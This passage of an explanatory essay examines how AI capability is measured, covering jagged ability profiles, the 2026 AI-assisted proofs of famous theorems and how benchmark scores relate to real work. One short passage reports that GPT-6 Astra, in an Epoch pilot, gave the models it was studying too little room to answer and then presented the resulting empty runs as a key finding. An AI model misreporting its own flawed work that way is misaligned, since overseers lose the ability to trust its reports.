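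The index is useful for following progress, but its units have no obvious meaning. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as that from 85 to 100. A model that gains 20 points on the index has improved at benchmarks, but readers can't tell from the score which new jobs it can do.

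The single scale stops working when people are added to it. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) explains that most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single measure of difficulty can put both groups in the right order. The project therefore estimated four abilities for each test taker. By late August 2026, the best models were ahead of human experts in scientific knowledge but still behind them on abstract puzzles.

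Science tests illustrate how large the differences can be. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the best model scored 94.6% and experts scored 81.2%. Skilled people without the relevant training scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. The project attributes this pattern to the tests rewarding breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

Its estimates are rough. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test taker and benchmark had a score, and four of ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently. Stronger models have appeared since August, so the experts may no longer lead on puzzles. But these details don't affect the reason for using more than one scale, which is that people and models find different things hard.

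### The uneven ability profile

A system has an uneven ability profile when it is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others that people find easier. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who later made forecasts from Deep Blue's win, described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move.

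Moravec's explanation was that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to make our ancestors good at seeing and moving, so we do these things without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it takes us conscious effort. How hard a task feels to us is therefore a poor measure of how much computation it requires. This explains why chess misled people, but it does not reliably predict which easy tasks will remain hard for machines, since people also find conversation easy and language models now manage it well.

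Language models showed a different kind of unevenness, among tasks that all involve text. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an exam for a business degree but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". The best-known study of the effect is a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. On 18 realistic tasks, consultants who used GPT-4 finished 12% more work and did it 25% faster than those without it. The researchers chose another task because GPT-4 handled it badly, though it seemed comparable to the rest. On that task, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

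The researchers called the boundary between these tasks a "jagged technological frontier". They chose the last task because it was hard for GPT-4, so the experiment shows that such tasks exist and can mislead professionals, but not how common they are. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may well handle that task.

Unevenness matters even if a model is good on average. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model's usefulness also depends on whether users can find out where it is reliable. Suppose a model gets 90% of an accountant's questions right and all its mistakes concern foreign tax. An accountant who knows this can trust the model with everything else, but one who doesn't has to check every answer.

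More recently, *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other cases of unevenness, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, longer reasoning lowers accuracy, or performance collapses as a problem gets more complex. The last kind makes it especially unreliable to judge a model by a few examples, because a model that solves a small version of a problem may fail on a larger one.

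*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that many of these failures come from specific missing abilities. One is metacognition, which includes noticing and correcting one's own mistakes. A person who is worse than a model at each step of a long job may still finish it, because the person catches mistakes before they build up. This explanation is plausible, but the paper presents it as a presumption, and gaps in training data could cause some of the same failures.

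### Predicting success from a profile

Several numbers might describe a model even if one cannot. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other minds. *Scales++* (2025), which uses a version of the method, describes how GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on every scale. Researchers then plot a model's success against each demand and use the curve to estimate its ability on that scale.

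Suppose a model can handle logical reasoning up to about level 4 but can understand other minds only up to level 2. It will probably fail a question that needs level 3 on both, even if it has solved much harder logic problems. A forecast based on its average score would miss this. The method can predict the model's success or failure on individual questions it has never seen.

These profiles also avoid the common factor's dependence on which models are in the sample, because each profile compares one model with the demands of the questions. But people chose the scales to be meaningful to people. If no scale covers irrelevant remarks or unusual formats, a model's profile will not predict the failures they cause.

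## Proofs of famous theorems as evidence of general ability

In 2026 AI systems solved several mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and observers drew conclusions from the proofs much as they had from Deep Blue's victory. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to what else a machine that can do it is capable of, so the difficulty of research mathematics does not by itself make the proofs strong evidence of general ability. If they are better evidence than chess was, it must be for another reason, such as the kind of system that produced them.

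### Four results

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, with an exponent that approaches 1 as n grows. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model found arrangements with at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and Daniel Litt, one of the first to comment, called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

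The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July. It concerns maps built from polynomials, which turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. As Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a map whose determinant is never zero has an inverse near every point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, a single polynomial map reverses the original everywhere. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample in a very casual post on X (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with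 prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample.

In September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI's system proved that a flow can break down in finite time if a smooth external force drives the fluid. The proof did not cover a fluid with no external force, so Howlett wrote in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seemed eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole".

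The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, dates from 1859. A known formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate there is off by at most about 1.1 million. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude in roughly six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

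### Who did what in the Riemann proof

Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach. Mathematicians had long ago proved an analogue of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system, and he tried to adapt one of those proofs to ordinary whole numbers. He steered Claude to a setting where this might work. Claude then did much of the technical work, including some in a field where Alpöge admits he has little expertise. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

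Alpöge and Claude wrote the argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. The result was 17 million lines long. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. People still have to make sure that the theorem at the end is the one they care about, because a computer will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers describe four checks that they completed within a day:

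1. The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted its wording there.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem he had proved with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The third check can be harder for less famous problems. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic published a proof about algebraic complexity three days later, it acknowledged in the paper that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the claims in the text.

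After these checks, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but hardly anyone could explain why. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short description of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Luke Sernau and others have since cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Readable explanations have also begun to appear.

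Quanta Magazine judged that this proof, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. The proof is therefore good evidence of what Claude can do when a specialist directs it, but weaker evidence of what it can do alone.

### Aaronson's twenty-year test

A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, imagined sending the news of the previous few weeks back twenty years. He asked whether he would have agreed then that it looked like the beginning of a singularity, a period in which AI advances so fast that it transforms everything else, and answered "yes, absolutely". He recalled that sceptics in 2006 had expected the first warning signs to be AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Clay Institute's.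 He thought these things had happened by September 2026.

Aaronson was especially impatient with people who deny that an AI success counts, name another task that would really impress them, and then do the same when AI manages that task. His "No backsies" rule forbids this pattern, which is known as the AI effect.

The rule is good because it holds people to a standard they set before they knew the outcome, but it does not ensure that the standard was sound. If Hofstadter had heard in 1979 about an unbeatable chess program, he would have concluded that the program was generally intelligent. The journalist George Johnson would have concluded something similar in 1997 if he had heard that a computer had beaten a Go champion. Both would have been wrong, because the winning programs were narrow. Sceptics in 2006 might have made the same mistake about the Clay problems.

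Aaronson's argument is still stronger than a similar argument about chess would have been. His sceptics had listed very different events, and a narrow system that could prove theorems would be unlikely to also break out of a test environment. He also cited dozens of other solved problems and rapid monthly improvement.

### Were the systems general-purpose?

Deep Blue could only play chess, while language models can do many kinds of work. A proof from a language model is therefore better evidence of high ability in a broad system than a proof from a program such as AlphaProof, which DeepMind built for mathematics. But this argument works only if the systems behind the four results really were general-purpose:

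| Result | System | General-purpose? | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Unreleased OpenAI model | Yes | A collection of Erdős's problems to try |
| Jacobian | Claude Fable | Yes | The question, and work with the model |
| Navier–Stokes | Unreleased OpenAI model, running as many agents | Unclear | The problem, and earlier work on the approach |
| Riemann | Claude | Yes | The general approach, and guidance |

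The unit distance result is the clearest case. OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, give it software for searching through proof strategies, or aim it at this problem. The proof also drew on algebraic number theory, a distant field whose specialists knew the necessary tools well but had not expected them to matter for this question. Erdős's arrangement of points can be understood through numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries, which create more pairs at unit distance.

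The Navier–Stokes system is harder to classify. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the underlying model was significantly better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, which could reflect either special training or general improvement. OpenAI tried the model on all six Clay problems still open, and it solved one. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which people use for many other things, then translated the proof into Lean in 17 hours.

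### Why mathematics may be a favourable case

The astrophysicist Adam Frank was among those who thought people were concluding too much from the proofs. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), he called them an achievement, "full stop", but said they had limited implications for the rest of science because mathematics follows formal rules, as chess does, while other sciences depend on experiments whose results nobody can work out in advance. A biologist also cannot derive the existence of living things from axioms and has to encounter them first.

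The difference in feedback matters a great deal. Suppose a model's attempts at a problem are right only 1% of the time. In 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%. If a computer can check the attempts, the model's users will almost certainly end up with a correct proof. If nothing can check them, the users have 500 answers, of which about five are right, and can't tell which. A company choosing a strategy or a doctor choosing a treatment usually has no such check. Etzioni and Finn had made much the same objection about AlphaGo.

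The computing budgets were also large. OpenAI began the Navier–Stokes effort with about 100 agents and increased the number to as many as 10,000 at once over about 88 hours. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, they would have done about a century of continuous work. Aaronson put the cost at $15 million or more. Readers can infer little from a benchmark score in an ordinary test setup about what such an effort can achieve, or from the resulting proof about what a customer will get for a few dollars. But not every result needed so much money. VentureBeat mentions that a 16-year-old student used AI on a laptop to solve some much less famous problems in combinatorics.

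It is also hard to say how much of the Navier–Stokes proof came from people. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered the approach. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had then spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours that two of the Clay problems had been solved. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents did not see Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before it was public, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. This resembles contamination, because if the model had learned from their drafts, the proof would be just as correct but weaker evidence that the model could find such an approach itself. The rumours may also have helped by suggesting that the problems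 could be solved.

### Proving theorems and doing mathematics

People had posed all four problems long before the models solved them. In April, a month before the first of these results, the mathematician David Bessis argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) that proving theorems is often not the hard part of mathematics. He gives one of his own theorems as an example. As soon as he thought of it, he knew that it was true and would be easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that "something like" it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He thinks those definitions were better work than the proof that made his reputation, which solved a classical problem.

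Bessis drew his distinction before the unit distance proof appeared, so he can't be accused of changing his standard in response to it. The proof fits the distinction fairly well, because the model applied existing concepts where nobody had expected them to be useful. But it is not clear that mathematicians can separate the two skills so cleanly. The number theorist Arul Shankar, in a comment that OpenAI published, thought the proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom, another mathematician who commented, asked himself whether people now understood discrete geometry better and gave only "a moderated yes".

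Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two views of mathematical progress in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026). In what she calls the checklist model, mathematics advances when someone solves a problem on a list of major ones. In the generative encounter model, progress is open-ended and depends partly on what people want and experience. 2026 was an extraordinary year on the checklist model, but on the generative encounter model, a proof that nobody understands may contribute little until people work out what it means.

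Her distinction helps explain why some mathematicians were distressed by results that others celebrated. Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student, wrote in July that he had been "screaming internally for days". Tao expected the mathematical community to become stronger. These views are mostly about what mathematicians will do next, and people who hold them may still agree about what the models can do.

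### What the proofs support

The deflationary claim is weaker here than it was for chess. Frank compared the proofs with the step-by-step application of formal rules, but that describes Lean better than it describes the models. Shannon explained in 1950 how a machine could choose chess moves by counting and comparing, and Deep Blue worked in broadly that way. Nobody had a similar method for finding these proofs. Tao remarked that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the Jacobian counterexample, even though anyone can check it very quickly.

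The proofs only modestly support the claim of general intelligence. A system that proves theorems in several fields must be able to reason at length, and general-purpose models had already shown their breadth in other ways. The proofs raise estimates of such models' best performance but show very little about what the models do badly. Aaronson thinks the singularity has begun, but he noted that AI does not yet do chores such as unloading his dishwasher.

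The proofs are strong evidence for the method claim, at least for problems with checkable answers. Two competing companies got results in geometry, algebra, fluid equations and number theory with language models they had trained to reason. They did not need to design a new kind of program for each field, whereas DeepMind had designed new kinds of programs for many of AlphaGo's successors.

The strength of the transfer claim depends on which other work people have in mind. OpenAI argued that a model able to keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant areas of knowledge would also be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine. There is some evidence from physics. In November Nathaniel Craig, a physicist and visiting scientist at OpenAI, reported progress on a decades-old problem with the Standard Model, the main theory of elementary particles. The problem is an obstacle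 to defining the theory on a grid of separate points in space and time. According to VentureBeat, Craig supplied a strategy and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work, which came with formal proofs in Lean. Craig called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

This suggests that the ability extends to mathematical problems within physics. But a computer could check formal proofs in this work too, which is what makes mathematics favourable. A new theory of the physical world is harder to judge. Later that month the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who also works at OpenAI, published an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity that he had developed with Astra. VentureBeat describes it as unverified and actively contested. A proof checker could at most confirm that the proposal's mathematics is consistent. Only observations can show whether gravity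 works that way. The nearest evidence about ordinary jobs comes from tests on paid work.

The proofs also give some support to the claim about pace, because they came sooner than well-informed people expected. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said of the six Clay problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." In August, after Claude had made progress on a related question, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. The proof came about three months later. Five days after that, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, brought forward the forecast for general AI that he had kept for nearly two decades.

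An early result in mathematics need not mean that other abilities will arrive early, as the forecasts about self-driving cars showed. The best reason to expect a connection is that the same models can help with AI research, which OpenAI said in May was the most important kind of research they would affect. But AI research suits these models less well than mathematics does. Researchers can score many experiments automatically, but the experiments take time and computing power, and decisions about which ones to run are hard to score.

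## How far benchmark scores predict real work

The first hospitals to buy Watson had little evidence of how well it would do their work beyond a quiz victory and some demonstrations. Buyers of language models now have better evidence, because researchers test the same models on exams, puzzles and commissioned work. The results are direct evidence about the practical form of the transfer claim, that a system with a high score will also be useful.

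### An exam, a set of games and a freelance job

Scores on three well-known benchmarks have risen steeply. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026, hold the latest records:

| Benchmark | Best score at first | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% (Fable 5.2, with tools) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted test setup) |
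| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) |

Fable's two scores come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation verified the ARC-AGI-3 result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions by specialists in more than a hundred subjects. One asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Each question has a single correct answer, so a computer can grade the responses. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain that they kept questions the leading models of the time had mostly got wrong, so the first scores were low partly by design. Bowman had pointed out this problem in tests built from a model's failures. Fable 5.2 also had tools, which on such tests usually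 means web search and a way to run code. Even so, answering three quarters of these questions takes a great deal of knowledge.

ARC-AGI-3 requires hardly any knowledge. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes it as a set of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions. The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people, so a system that finishes a level inefficiently gets only partial credit. The test's design roughly follows Chollet's advice to test systems on new tasks.

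*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, mostly work that freelancers had already done for clients. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. In one project, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut centre stone, plus realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and the agent gets credit only if a majority decides that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

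In 2025 the agents' work on most projects fell far short of what clients had asked for. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Agents commonly submitted incomplete work, such as an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2% of the total value.

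A project is harder to complete than an exam question partly because many things have to go right. Suppose a project has ten parts, all of which must be acceptable, and an agent's success on one part does not affect the others. An agent that gets each part right 70% of the time will complete only about 3% of such projects, since 0.7<sup>10</sup> is 0.028. At 90% it will complete about 35%, and at 95% about 60%. Steady improvement on the parts could therefore look like years of failure followed by a sudden rise in completed projects.

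### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI, which publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, has tested models on tasks its own employees do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the round of tests Epoch published in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would have. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

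In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for employees. They still count a 65% score as a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. The models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and worst where they had to use judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

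In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to check its own work.

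No model met the standard on any task, partly because of which tasks were in the test. By October, Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and its staff now partly automate that job. If a test drops each task once models can do it, models will always look unable to do the work. In February, when Epoch's Anson Ho tried to hand over his own job to models, they failed every task.

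The November scores also show that a general index may reveal little about a particular employer's work. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an earlier example of differences the index can hide. GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering (164 to 167).

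Eleven or so tasks at one organisation are a small sample, and another work test, GDPx, ranks the same two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but describes it as bad at software engineering. GDPx is also much harder. The best model scored 12% when the test came out in early November, according to *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). A company choosing between the two models would learn more from testing them on a few of its own tasks than from either ranking.

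The next table shows puzzle and work results for the same models. The 79% figure is from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's work test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 79% (standard setup) | 41.3% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% (adapted setup) | about 21% | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (standard), 100% (adapted) | no result | 65% |

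GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect puzzle score and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But it could complete only about a fifth of the freelance projects. A buyer who judged it by its exam and puzzle scores would have greatly overestimated how much work it could do. Still, newer models have generally done better than older ones on both kinds of test, so higher scores were at least a sign of more useful models.

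### Task length and programmers' output

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues recorded how long skilled people took over a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ h)

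A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a fifteen-minute one. In early 2025 the longest horizon was about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

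METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check most of the results, so success on them does not show that a model could replace a programmer for a day. When METR had a 2025 model work on real open-source software, its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of the work METR reviewed by hand was ready to use. Some of it lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, which the automatic tests did not check for.

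Task length also stops predicting difficulty when the work is more varied. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, success on the Remote Labor Index stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. If longer projects have more parts, this suggests the ten-part calculation is too simple, because the type of parts seems to matter more than the number.

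In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had saved them time. Models' high benchmark scores did not translate into faster work for these developers, even though programming is where models are strongest and where gains ought to appear first.

Two studies from 2026 found much larger benefits, at least in the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the firm did not later reverse a larger share of them. This is good evidence that the extra code was usable, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done, because developers with a target can split their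 work into smaller pull requests.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that in a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Suppose, for example, that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it take as long as before. The release then takes 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, so the team can publish about 30% more releases. A benchmark that correctly measured the model's coding would still overstate its effect on the finished product.

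### Reading the 100% score on ARC-AGI-3

After GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and nearly as well on FrontierMath, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was saying artificial general intelligence had arrived. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 100%. A reader who sees such a headline can ask:

1. What did anyone build specially for the test?
2. What did the test setup supply?
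3. Were the tasks new to the model and its developers?
4. What was the human baseline?
5. How did the model do on a nearby task?

Special-purpose software can go far in games like these. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that played the preview version without any learning. It kept a map of the screens it had reached and the actions that linked them, and tried the most promising untried actions first. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, far more than the best language models of the time, and came third on the private leaderboard. Solving levels was therefore weak evidence of reasoning. The full benchmark's score is better evidence because it penalises wasted actions, which lowers the score of this kind of systematic search. Nobody built GPT-6.2 Astra just to play these games, but its score of 100%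 depended on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

GPT-6 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup. The adapted setup preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, according to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents. Without this, a model may have to work out the rules of a game again from the record of its moves. Kolasani and colleagues' chess models had a similar handicap because each move started a new conversation.

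If ChatGPT and Codex keep the model's reasoning between steps, as MindStudio suggests, the adapted score may be closer to what customers get. But the standard score is the one to compare with other models, and on it Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 79% to 70.3%. A chart with Astra's adapted score of 100% next to Fable's 79% would reverse the order only because the setups differed. MindStudio criticised OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of comparison, because it set that model's adapted score against results that older models got under less favourable conditions.

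The final test used new games of a familiar type. The foundation had released a preview in July 2025, so developers had over a year to practise on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that developers had already overfitted earlier ARC tests as their training data increasingly targeted those tests, which is why its designers emphasised novelty. The rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months could reflect a broad improvement in exploring unfamiliar situations, practice at this kind of game, or both.

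The human baseline shows that a score of 100% here differs greatly from AlphaGo's superhuman play. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and people could solve every game in the third version. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that GPT-6 Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which he considered effectively human parity on this benchmark. The models caught up with people at something people find easy, which is still an important result because it had been one of AI's clearest weaknesses.

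Epoch's tests on the card game Slay the Spire are similar, because they also require a model to play a long game through a screen without help. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win about 85%. The game is almost ten years old and training data includes a lot of writing about it, so the researchers also tested its 2026 sequel. There, GPT-6 Astra won 35% at the hardest difficulty and the best players about 95%. The model trailed the best players by 68 percentage points in the old game and 60 in the new one, so that writing does not seem to explain much of its success. Despite its nearly perfect ARC-AGI-3 score, the model was still far behind experts at a longer and harder game.

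Given these answers, the 100% score is good evidence that a model can work out simple, unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do when the setup preserves its reasoning. The answers do not support Brockman's conclusion. According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team cautioned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, but called the result a real step forward in interactive reasoning.

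### Missing tools or missing abilities?

People disagree about why models do worse at work than on exams. On one view, the models are able enough but lack the information and tools that employees have. Brendan Foody, whose company Mercor helped create a workplace test called APEX-Agents, points out that workers don't get all their context in one place and have to gather it from Slack, Google Drive and other programs. Data Phoenix reports that the best models scored only about 24% on the test's tasks from consulting, banking and law. If missing information and tools explain the gap, scores should rise as companies connect models to their systems, even if the models stay the same.

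Scores also depend on the test setup. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index when it worked by typing commands, but 0.8% when it had to operate programs on a screen. For a later round, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor if needed. A second agent criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 scored 15.8% with this setup, so some of the improvement over the 2.5% of 2025 came from the setup. The budget was also generous, at up to $150 a project for Fable 5, when half the original projects had cost $200 or less.

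The opposing view is that models fail work tests because they lack the necessary abilities. This seems the better explanation for most failures on the Remote Labor Index and at Epoch, because both tests supplied the context. The freelancers who had done the Remote Labor Index projects provided the briefs and files, and Epoch gave its models what a new employee would get. Even with all its software and time, Fable 5 failed 84% of the Remote Labor Index projects. Mazeika and colleagues found that many of the earlier failures occurred because agents could not check and correct their own work, especially when it involved sound, images or interaction.

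In one of GPT-5.5's projects, a client had asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was meant to show was crude and malformed. A judge would notice the flaws only by opening the 3D model in the right program.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. After being tuned on older models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. An AI judge may therefore compare models fairly well but poorly estimate how much of their work a client would accept.

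The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because the critic agent was part of the setup but supplied an ability that the worker lacked. A company that can buy the worker and critic together doesn't need to care which explanation is right, but its employees need to know where the combination fails. Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". The term fits a model that can do original research and still misjudge a routine design job.

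The gap has narrowed quickly. In January 2026 The Washington Post quoted Jason Hausenloy, a researcher on the Remote Labor Index, as saying that current models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs". That was fair, since the models then completed 2.5% of the projects. In July, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported that Fable 5 completed about 16% in a new round, and in November Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Anyone who had taken the low scores to mean that such work was safe from automation for many years would have had to reconsider within ten months.

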